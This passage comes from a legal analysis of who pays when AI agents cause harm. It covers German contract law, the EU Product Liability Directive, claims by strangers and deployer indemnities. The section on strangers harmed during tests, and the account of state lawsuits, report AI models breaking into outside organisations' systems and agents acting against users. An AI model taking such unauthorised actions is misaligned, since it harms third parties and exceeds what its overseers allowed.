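The 1993 directive doesn't protect businesses, but German law does. Germany's Civil Code regulates standard terms, which one party drafts for repeated use and doesn't genuinely negotiate. These terms are void if they unreasonably disadvantage the other party contrary to good faith. In consumer contracts, the Code forbids standard terms that limit liability for negligent injury, or for any harm caused by gross negligence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that such terms are void against businesses too.

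Under German law, a supplier can't use standard terms to exclude liability for breaching the duties its customer most depends on, known as cardinal duties, even if the breach involves only ordinary negligence. It may limit that liability, but only to the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract. A cap of twelve months' fees isn't based on that loss. If an agent edits hospital records, a failure could foreseeably cost the deployer much more than $3 million.

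German courts also refuse to narrow an overbroad clause to make it valid, even if it includes the words "to the extent permitted by law". A cap with no exception for gross negligence therefore fails completely, even if the developer was only slightly careless. The deployer could then claim its full $40 million in contract, including lost profits, and German law would presume that a developer in breach was at fault. A court might still reduce the award if the deployer had kept no backups.

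German companies have long complained that these rules make ordinary commercial liability caps almost impossible, and some choose Swiss law to avoid the rules. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to relax them for contracts between large companies.

### What European customers sign

Anthropic's business terms avoid most of these rules. Customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) contract with Anthropic Ireland instead of the American company. Irish law governs the contract, and any arbitration takes place in Dublin instead of San Francisco. The contract has the same disclaimer, exclusion and cap as an American customer's.

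Irish law has no general reasonableness test for liability caps in service contracts between businesses. Because the supplier is an Irish company, a deployer in London would struggle to show that Anthropic chose Irish law mainly to evade the 1977 Act. A deployer in Berlin couldn't simply invoke German law either. A business that signs these terms therefore gets little help from Europe's strictest controls on business contracts, unless it is large enough to negotiate a different governing law.

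Developers can't avoid consumer law this way, because consumers generally keep the mandatory protections of the country where they live. Most of the services that Pandit and colleagues studied accepted this in their terms, though Anthropic told users only that they "may have legal rights".

### AI as a product

For some kinds of harm, EU law overrides the contract. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, even if customers access it through the cloud, and treats the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts have left open whether software is a product.

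A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Information is not a product, so a developer could argue that the directive does not cover a chatbot's bad advice, but that argument would hardly work for an agent that deletes files.

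Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally.

Under the directive, a subscriber whose AI agent destroyed their family photos could claim the cost of restoring them, but a self-employed accountant whose agent destroyed client files could not. Lost income can be claimed only if it results from a harm the directive lists, such as an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) uses JPMorgan to illustrate the gap, because the bank leaves losses from an AI agent with the client and the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

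### The ban on waivers

Article 15 of the directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude this liability "in relation to the injured person". National laws cannot cap it either. A $240 limit therefore has no effect on a covered claim, however minor the developer's mistake. Warnings give the developer little protection, because a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". A court can reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by failing to install a safety update, but not because a deployer was partly at fault.

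According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An AI agent comes close to fitting that description. The developer still has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but this is harder to prove than a lack of foreseeability in an American negligence case. The developer's own ignorance is irrelevant, and it must take account of new research for as long as it can still update the model.

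Countries differ on whether to keep this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Germany and most other states that have drafted or passed laws have kept it, while Finland's draft leaves it out. Under that draft, a Finnish patient could recover damages even if nobody could have found the fault.

### Open-source models

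The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model for free and a company builds it into a medical product, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. The supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

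A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case. If its licence restricts how people use the model, the software may not qualify as open source anyway, since the directive describes open-source software as free for anyone to run, change and share.

### Between developer and deployer

If a deployer builds a defective model into its product, an injured person can sue both companies, and each is liable for the full amount. The developer is not liable if the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions. Whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law, but Article 15 doesn't protect either of them in that dispute. A $3 million cap can't stop patients from recovering damages from the developer, but it might stop a deployer that has compensated them from passing the cost back.

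The directive expressly lets a manufacturer agree to waive any claim against a small software company whose component it uses. Leading AI developers are far too big to qualify, and it is less clear whether they can make the same deal. Germany's draft law left this provision out. According to Freeman and colleagues, the German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allowed such waivers, which suggests that a company's size would not matter in Germany.

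### When and where the directive applies

The new rules cover products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that it was corrected. Older models stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. An update can bring an older model under the new rules if it substantially modifies the model, for instance by creating a new hazard and changing performance in a way the developer's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

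Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

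If a country is late in implementing the directive, an injured person generally can't rely on it against a private company. They would have to use the older national law, and might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, although CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement it. British claimants who can't prove negligence have to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for goods and may not cover an AI model that people use online.

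### The two accidents in Europe

Suppose both accidents happened in Europe, with a model that the new directive covers.

| Who loses | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer: $40 million | Cap must be reasonable, if UK law governs the contract | Outside the directive; cap probably fails under German law but holds under Irish law |
| The hospitals: $460 million | Negligence claim probably fails because the loss is purely financial | Outside the directive; depends on national law |
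| Patients and other strangers: $1.5 billion | Must prove negligence, or that the model is a product | Individuals can claim for injury and private property without proving carelessness |
| Subscribers: $2 billion | Cap must be fair | Outside the directive; cap must be fair |

The patients gain most from the directive because they don't have to prove carelessness and can recover everything from the developer once the deployer's $100 million has run out. The ban on waivers matters little to them, since they never agreed to the developer's terms. Third-party companies can't use the directive, even for damaged property.

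The hospitals would have a better chance of compensation in some countries than in others. German negligence law, like American law, seldom compensates purely financial loss, while French law often does. But under a 2024 ruling by France's highest civil court, if French hospitals relied on the developer's breach of its contract with the deployer, the developer could enforce that contract's limits on liability against them.

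The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. The directive would not have given the hospitals a claim where national law gave them none. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by its withdrawal and the renewed calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament is divided on whether to try again.

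The subscribers cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive if the agent only cost them money. They would have to sue for breach of contract and argue that the cap is unfair. In the EU, a consumer association could do this for many subscribers at once under a 2020 directive on representative actions. If it won on both points and all 2 million subscribers took part, the developer would owe the full $2 billion.

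## People and governments that never signed

Patients in the hospital case never agreed to the developer's terms, so the liability cap does not bind them. The same is true of most people a misbehaving model could hurt, and of governments that might sue on the public's behalf. Their claims can still fail, but because of tort law rather than the developer's terms.

### Why a contract can't remove a stranger's claim

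A patient who received the wrong dose would have their own claim in tort, which doesn't require a contract. People can give up their own claims, and sometimes those of someone they are entitled to act for. The patient gave up nothing, and the deployer had no authority to act for the patient when it accepted the developer's terms, so the patient still has a claim. Without this rule, a haulage firm and a brake manufacturer could agree that neither would have to compensate people hit by the firm's lorries.

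In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty."

Two lawsuits over the same deaths show why it matters whether someone agreed to a developer's terms. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) quote the suit over Adams's death, which calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". Soelberg's estate is also suing, and Courthouse News reports that both estates make the same legal claims, including defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI could try to apply its consumer terms to Soelberg's estate, but it had no agreement with Adams.

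A contract can still affect a lawsuit brought by someone who never signed it, because it can be used as evidence. A ban on clinical use doesn't bind patients, but it might persuade a jury that the deployer was mainly to blame for their injuries.

### Apparent exceptions

Courts sometimes hold people to contracts they didn't sign. In *Covington v. Aban Offshore Ltd*, a federal appeals court noted that ordinary principles of contract and agency law can justify this. In most such cases, the person authorised somebody else to sign, took over another person's claim or is trying to benefit from the contract.

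A user's terms may bind heirs who sue on a claim they inherited from the user. The arbitration agreement in the Waffle House case covered the worker's "heirs, executors, administrators, successors and assigns". But if an agent wiped a subscriber's files and switched off his daughter's insulin pump, his terms wouldn't limit her claim for her own injury. That claim never belonged to him, so this would be true even if she inherited everything he owned.

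Someone who relies on a contract usually has to accept its limits. Suppose a hospital sued the developer for breaking its promise to the deployer that the agent would work as documented. The hospital would first have to show that the promise was meant to benefit it. If it did, the $3 million cap would probably apply. A negligence claim doesn't depend on the promise, so the cap would not limit it.

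The developer has a better chance of using the *deployer's* terms. Software contracts often provide that neither the seller "nor its suppliers" will be liable for lost revenue. If the hospitals agreed to such a clause, the developer could argue that it is one of those suppliers and can enforce the clause, because California lets an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for its benefit. This would be a real obstacle for the hospitals because they agreed to the limit, though they could still challenge it on the usual grounds, such as gross negligence.

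The same device wouldn't work against the patients unless they had also signed something. A hospital could name its technology suppliers in its admission form, but the California Supreme Court struck down a hospital's release in *Tunkl*, and a similar release probably wouldn't protect a supplier either.

### Governments

Eric Baker, a Waffle House grill operator, had a seizure 16 days after starting work, and the company fired him. He had agreed to take any employment dispute to arbitration. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, sued Waffle House for disability discrimination. It asked for an order to stop the practice, and for back pay and damages for Baker. A federal appeals court let the agency seek the order but not the money, because Baker had agreed to arbitrate.

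The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Congress had given the agency its own power to sue for this money, and the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the agency shouldn't be able to do for an employee what the employee had agreed not to do for himself.

The case was about where a claim is heard, not how much it is worth, so a developer could argue that a state seeking compensation for subscribers must accept their $240 cap. The majority's reasoning makes that argument difficult, because the state hasn't agreed to the cap either. However, a state attorney general has only the powers that state law provides, which vary by state. The majority also accepted that a victim's own settlement would reduce what the agency could recover for them, so a subscriber who had already settled for $240 might get less from a later state suit.

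State governments have begun to sue AI developers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that agents have committed computer crimes or acted against their users' intentions, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

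Florida sued OpenAI in June. In September, its attorney general asked a judge to temporarily stop the company from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). No clause in a customer's contract could prevent a court from making such an order.

Public penalties could matter a lot in the subscriber case, where the developer's terms are most effective against private claims. California's Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If the developer had misled subscribers about the assistant's safety, and a court counted one violation for each of the 2 million subscribers, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. Judges have wide discretion and rarely impose penalties near the maximum. The money would go to the government, so the subscribers could still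 be left with their losses.

Governments also bring few cases. In the 2000 fiscal year, the EEOC received 79,896 complaints of discrimination and filed 291 lawsuits. A $2 billion accident would surely attract some attorney general's attention, but a thousand small accidents might not.

### Duty and causation

A private plaintiff who never signed a contract with the developer must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. California courts presume a duty when the harm is physical, according to *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019). They then consider whether an exception is justified, given factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how much the duty would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available.

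When courts decide whether a duty exists, they judge foreseeability by the general kind of conduct involved. Anyone can foresee that a faulty agent with access to medical records might hurt patients, which weakens a developer's objection that it can't owe a duty to everyone its customers serve. Whether the developer could have foreseen the particular fault matters later, when the jury decides if it was careless.

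The stranger must then prove causation. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects causation to decide many of the suits over chatbots and violence. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not necessarily the only one. If an AI agent doubles the dose in a patient's record and a nurse gives that dose without checking, both mistakes can count as causes.

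Courts also refuse to hold a defendant liable for consequences that are too remote, a limit known as proximate cause. This limit is unlikely to defeat a claim by the patient who received the double dose, but it might defeat one by someone who crashed while driving to a more distant hospital because the nearest one had closed its emergency department.

### The Florida State University shooting

Causation and duty are harder to establish when another person commits a crime. On 17 April 2025 a student shot and killed two people at Florida State University. One was Tiru Chabba, who worked for a food service company and was on campus on business. In May 2026 his widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the student plan the attack. A survivor filed another suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

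*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes Chabba as a foreseeable bystander. Joshi claims that ChatGPT was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn the public and that the company was negligent to let the student keep using it. For the last claim, she relies on OpenAI's own rules, which the company cited as a defence in the Raine case. She alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that the student was breaking its usage policies, and that it could have suspended his account.

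OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the student planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Free speech is also in dispute, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. None of the reported defences relies on a waiver or a liability cap.

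Much may depend on whether the court sees this as a case about failing to warn or about actively helping. American law rarely requires anyone to warn others about a dangerous person. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), under which a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient has seriously threatened. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a very different relationship with each of them than a psychotherapist has with a patient. But if ChatGPT actively helped the student, Joshi doesn't need an exception, because people ordinarily have a duty not to increase the risk of harm through their own carelessness.

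OpenAI could still argue that the student's crime, not its product, caused the death, though this defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. A company spokesman told the Associated Press, in a story published by Fortune (2026), that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and hadn't encouraged anything illegal. OpenAI could use this to argue that the student would have done the same without ChatGPT, and so the chatbot was hardly a substantial factor.

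A stranger is in a stronger position if the company already knows who is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge soon ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs. She did not have to prove that OpenAI owed her damages to get this protection.

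### Strangers harmed during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did in fact have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm helping with the tests. Just over a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a system it was testing had hacked another technology company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

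These organisations hadn't agreed to any terms for the tests. If one happened to be an Anthropic customer, Anthropic could have tried to apply its business cap, but the argument would have been weak because the intrusion had nothing to do with any service the customer had bought.

Leaving a test connected to the internet by mistake looks like ordinary negligence. A customer might have to prove gross negligence to recover more than the cap, but a stranger doesn't. The developer isn't always the responsible party, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access during a test. A victim of that test might have had a better claim against the institute than against Anthropic.

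The biggest obstacle for these organisations would be proving a loss. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that trespass to a computer system requires damage to the system or interference with how it works, so unwanted access alone isn't enough. Negligence law often doesn't cover financial losses such as the cost of investigating an intrusion.

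Victims may also not know they have a claim. Two of the three organisations were unaware of the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and might never have found out otherwise. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts, and began that review only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure.

### A gas leak in Los Angeles

In October 2015 natural gas began leaking from an underground storage facility near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb of about 30,000 people. Residents had headaches and nosebleeds, and about 15,000 people moved out temporarily. The Southern California Gas Company took four months to bring the leak under control. Local businesses lost many of their customers. Some of them, including a taekwondo school and a day care centre, sued the company for lost income on behalf of every business within five miles.

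None of the plaintiffs alleged injury or property damage. The trial judge let their claims continue, reasoning that companies that don't pay the full cost of accidents will spend too little on preventing them. The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the gas company had no duty in negligence to protect the plaintiffs from purely financial loss.

Cuéllar mainly objected that the court couldn't find a sensible limit on who could claim. If a shop 4.9 miles from the leak could claim, the court saw no good reason to refuse one 5.1 miles away, or the shops' suppliers, or employees who lost shifts. It was also unclear when the losses ended. The five-mile limit roughly matched the area from which people had been relocated, and making liability depend on that area would give a company a reason to resist evacuations. Cuéllar conceded that the outcome was imperfect and called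 it the "least-worst rule".

The worry about evacuations also applies to AI. A developer that finds a dangerous fault may have to switch off a model that thousands of businesses depend on. If the developer had to compensate them all for lost income, it would have a reason to leave the model running.

The main exception is for a "special relationship", in which somebody carries out a transaction that was meant to benefit the claimant and does it badly. California courts have applied this to a notary who botched a will, at the expense of the woman who should have inherited, and to a builder who finished work on a restaurant late. The restaurant could claim its lost income even though the building's owner had hired the builder.

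The hospitals could compare themselves to the restaurant, since the deployer bought API access to serve them. The comparison is strongest if the developer adapted its agent for hospitals or advertised it for medical records, and weak if the developer sold the same access to everyone and never asked what the deployer's software did.

The hospitals could also argue that a court can identify those affected from the deployer's customer list, without drawing an arbitrary line on a map. The gas leak ruling left open whether the same problems arise in cyberspace, and cited *Dittman v. UPMC*, a 2018 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for financial losses after a data breach. The hospitals might also argue that corrupted records are damaged property, though courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. The developer would respond that hospitals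 are experienced buyers that could have insured themselves or negotiated better terms with the deployer.

The gas company still faced large costs. By 2019 it had reported spending $450 million on remedial measures and agreeing to a $120 million settlement with local authorities, and about 50,000 people and businesses had claimed property damage in other lawsuits. Cuéllar also noted that California's legislature had already changed the rule for oil spills, so that people whose income depends on natural resources can recover lost profits without proving fault. The legislature could do the same for AI accidents.

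### The claims that survive

In the hospital case, ordinary negligence by the developer would probably lead to these results in California:

| Claimant | Loss | Main obstacle | Most they could recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $40 million | Liability cap | $3 million |
| Hospitals | $460 million | Economic loss rule | Probably nothing |
| Patients and other strangers | $1.5 billion | Proving carelessness and causation | $1.5 billion |

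The cap saves the developer $37 million, while the economic loss rule saves it $460 million and would do so even if its contracts had no exculpatory clauses.

Even the patients might not collect everything they are owed. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, each careless defendant must pay for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault. Each may still have to pay all the financial losses from an injury, such as medical bills and lost wages. Suppose $600 million of the $1.5 billion is for pain and suffering, and the jury finds the developer and the deployer equally at fault. The developer would owe $1.2 billion. The deployer would owe the remaining $300 million but has only $100 million, so the patients would be at least $200 million short.

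## Passing the bill to deployers: indemnities and open-model licences

A developer that can't stop injured patients from suing may still have an indemnity that requires the deployer to reimburse it. If patients in the hospital case won $1.5 billion from the developer, it would owe them the money and would then claim that amount from the deployer.

Unlike a waiver, which can leave an injured person without compensation, an indemnity doesn't restrict that person's claim. But it can ruin a deployer that did nothing wrong. It usually also includes a duty to defend, which makes the deployer pay the developer's lawyers.

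### What deployers promise

Under its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI can bill customers for third-party claims related to those customers' content, breaches of the agreement or "Customer Applications". The deployer's hospital software is a Customer Application, so the last category would cover nearly every patient's claim, even if the deployer had followed all of OpenAI's rules.

Anthropic asks its business customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to the data they supply and to uses that break its policies. They don't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. For example, if Anthropic skipped a safety test that SB 53 required, the customer could refuse to pay for the resulting harm.

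A deployer that obeyed Anthropic's policies could still face an argument about data, because the hospital records it gave the model count as the deployer's inputs. The deployer could reply that the patients are complaining about what the agent did to the records, not about the records themselves.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the deployer covers | Those related to its applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement | Those related to its inputs and data, or to prohibited uses |
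| Exceptions for the developer's own conduct | None listed | Fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law, breach of the agreement |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Does the liability cap apply? | No | No |

The deployer could recover no more than $3 million of its own $40 million loss, but could owe the developer up to $1.5 billion because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

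OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also appears to make customers responsible for more. The older terms required them to cover claims about their input. The new agreement requires them to cover claims about "Customer Content", which OpenAI had earlier defined as input and output together. If that definition still applies, customers must now also cover claims about what the model produces.

US federal agencies get better terms from OpenAI. Their version, which the government approved in April 2026, contains no customer indemnity, and its liability cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended payments that Congress hasn't authorised, so OpenAI had to drop the indemnity to sell to them. It did so, which suggests that it can afford to sell access without one.

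Both companies let whoever pays for a claim control the defence and choose the lawyers. After a catastrophe, a deployer with $100 million would control the defence of a $1.5 billion claim against the developer. The developer might well prefer to give up the indemnity and run its own defence.

### What developers promise in return

Developers also indemnify their business customers, but mainly against intellectual property claims. If an author sues the deployer because the model reproduced a chapter of a novel, the developer pays, but the indemnity does not cover a patient's lawsuit over a prescription the model changed.

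Even the protection for intellectual property has exceptions. OpenAI won't pay if the customer should have known the output was infringing, ignored the safety features provided, or combined the output with another company's product. It also excludes beta services. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its model with other companies' technology, which most deployers do.

Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, two lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explain that developers introduced these indemnities because customers worried about copyright claims. They add that customers can pay for enterprise terms that raise the caps and reduce their own liability. A deployer spending $3 million a year might negotiate a narrower indemnity of its own, while a start-up probably couldn't.

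Developers could cover injuries on terms similar to those they offer for copyright claims, for instance by paying unless the deployer had switched off the safeguards. They have a reasonable argument for treating injuries differently, because copyright claims often concern training data, which the developer chose, whereas the risk of injury depends heavily on what a deployer does with the model. An agent that edits prescriptions, for example, is more dangerous than one that schedules cleaners. But the risk of copying also depends on what customers ask the model to write, and developers deal with that by excluding careless customers from the indemnity.

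### The 2023 criticism

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was responding to a proposal to apply the EU's AI Act only to companies at the end of the supply chain. Supporters expected those companies to demand safety assurances from developers. The institute found that all five disclaimed warranties, and it thought small deployers had too little bargaining power to get better terms.

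It identified Anthropic's indemnity as the most far-reaching. Businesses that used Anthropic's API had to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had broken no rule. Four of the five developers had a narrower indemnity for customers who broke the developer's terms.

Anthropic has since dropped that requirement, added the exceptions for its own misconduct and agreed to cover intellectual-property claims. OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity is now closer than Anthropic's to the one the institute criticised, because it covers any claim related to a customer's application. The institute's complaint about warranties is also slightly out of date, because OpenAI now gives businesses its limited warranty about documentation.

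### Paying for the developer's own carelessness

California courts are reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence. In *Goldman v. Ecco-Phoenix* (1964), the Supreme Court of California accepted that an agreement can indemnify a company against its own negligence, but only if it is "clear and explicit". Courts interpret any ambiguity against the company seeking indemnity.

The Supreme Court of California calls an indemnity clause "general" if it doesn't address the indemnified company's own negligence. Daily Journal's *Indemnity primer* explains that such a clause doesn't protect a company that was actively negligent unless the parties clearly intended it to.

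This could defeat the developer in the hospital case, because its negligence looks active. Neither OpenAI's indemnity nor Anthropic's mentions the developer's negligence. Anthropic could argue that its list of exceptions implies that the indemnity covers everything else, including negligence. The deployer could answer that Anthropic named negligence in its liability cap and could have done the same in the indemnity.

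The result is harder to predict if the deployer was careless too. *When Indemnitors And Indemnitees Jointly Cause A Loss* (Lawrence, 2017) describes two California appeals that reached opposite results on similarly worded clauses. In one, a general contractor that was partly to blame for a loss recovered nothing from its subcontractor. If a jury found the developer and the deployer equally at fault, a judge who followed that case would not enforce the indemnity at all.

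Legal fees are a separate risk for the deployer. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the California Supreme Court made a window manufacturer pay towards a builder's defence even though a jury had found that the manufacturer wasn't negligent. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the duty to defend begins when the claim arrives, before anyone knows who was at fault. A deployer could therefore spend millions of dollars on the developer's lawyers before establishing that it didn't owe the damages.

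Developers could fix the weakness in their indemnities by adding a sentence that expressly covers their own negligence. The Deepwater Horizon litigation suggests how much protection that might give them.

### The Deepwater Horizon ruling

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing millions of gallons of oil. Transocean owned the rig and BP had hired it. Under their contract, Transocean took responsibility for pollution that began at or above the water's surface and BP for pollution that began below it. Each promised to indemnify the other whatever the cause, expressly including "gross" negligence.

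Judge Carl Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held in *Order and Reasons* (2012) that BP had to cover compensatory damages for the underwater pollution even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. He rejected BP's argument that public policy forbade an indemnity for gross negligence.

Barbier acknowledged that courts refuse to enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence. But a waiver leaves the victim with nothing, whereas fishermen harmed by the spill could still sue Transocean, and BP's promise only changed who paid them. By this reasoning, an AI developer whose gross negligence voided its liability cap might still be able to enforce an indemnity. The ruling applied federal maritime law, so a California court wouldn't have to follow it.

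Two of Barbier's other reasons apply poorly to AI contracts. He thought Transocean still had a motive to be careful, because the contract left it responsible for its crew, its rig and any surface pollution. An AI developer doesn't take on a comparable share of the risk when it agrees to cover copyright claims. Barbier also noted that BP and Transocean had roughly equal bargaining power. BP's market value in 2011 was $133 billion and Transocean's was $16 billion, but both were large companies that knew their business was dangerous. A small deployer that clicked through standard terms has a better case than BP had for escaping its promise to indemnify the developer.

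Barbier refused to let Transocean pass on punitive damages to BP, since they would hardly punish Transocean if BP paid them. He ruled the same way on civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. Courts set those penalties partly according to how culpable the polluter was and what it can afford, so a penalty set for one company may be wrong for another. A developer that owed California a penalty for breaking SB 53 would face the same objection if it tried to make a deployer pay.

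BP also argued that Transocean had lost its indemnity by maintaining the rig poorly and training its crew badly. Barbier doubted this but left the question open, because a party that breaks a fundamental obligation might lose the benefit of the other party's promise. A deployer could try the same argument against a developer that had never tested its agent.

Transocean agreed to pay its own $1 billion penalty under the Clean Water Act (EPA, *Transocean Settlement*, 2013). In 2014 Barbier found BP grossly negligent (gCaptain). He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, another contractor. He also confirmed that BP's promise to cover compensatory damages was enforceable (Backwell, *Transocean Steers Clear of BP Punitive Damages*, 2014). Transocean could therefore pass the compensatory claims over the underwater oil to BP, despite its share of the fault.

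### What a $100 million deployer can pay

Transocean's indemnity was valuable because BP could afford to honour it. In the hospital case, the deployer has $100 million left, so even if a court enforced the indemnity in full and nobody else had a claim on that money, the developer would recover less than 7% of the $1.5 billion it owes the patients.

The deployer's other creditors would get less as well. Suppose the developer pays the patients in full, and the hospitals sue the deployer for their $460 million. Without an indemnity, the hospitals could collect the whole $100 million, or about 22 cents on the dollar. With one, the developer would also claim $1.5 billion. If the two shared the $100 million in proportion to their claims, the developer would take about $76.5 million and leave the hospitals with $23.5 million, or five cents on the dollar. The developer's terms can't take away the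 hospitals' claim, because the hospitals never agreed to them, but an indemnity can take most of the money available to pay it.

The indemnity protects the developer much better in a smaller accident. If the agent injured one patient and the damages were $2 million, the deployer could pay them in full. An enforceable indemnity could therefore relieve the developer of most everyday claims but leave it with nearly the whole cost of a catastrophe.

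A developer could make a deployer's indemnity worth more by requiring the deployer to buy insurance, as the drilling company did in the CAZA case. But the $10 million of cover in that contract would pay less than 1% of a $1.5 billion claim.

### Licences for open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights usually has no negotiated contract with the people who download them, and often doesn't know who they are. It relies on a licence, which lets them use the model on certain conditions. Many developers use standard licences written for ordinary software. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 that August. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama.

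All three licences supply the model "as is", but they differ in what else they exclude:

| Licence | Liability excluded | Indemnity from the user |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | All claims and damages, in contract, tort or otherwise | None |
| Apache 2.0 | All damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise | Only from someone who redistributes the model and offers a warranty or takes on other liability |
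| Llama 3 | Lost profits, and indirect and punitive damages | For any outsider's claim related to using or distributing the model |

Apache 2.0 gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as examples of conduct for which the law may impose liability. Meta's exclusion of liability is the narrowest of the three because it doesn't cover direct losses, such as the cost of repairing a damaged computer. But its indemnity is broader than any in OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms. A hobbyist who shared a modified copy of Llama 3 would in theory have to cover every claim against Meta related to that copy.

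### Whether downloading creates a contract

Someone who clicks "I accept" on Meta's website before downloading the weights has probably made a contract, but someone who copies them from another site and never opens the text file containing the licence may not have.

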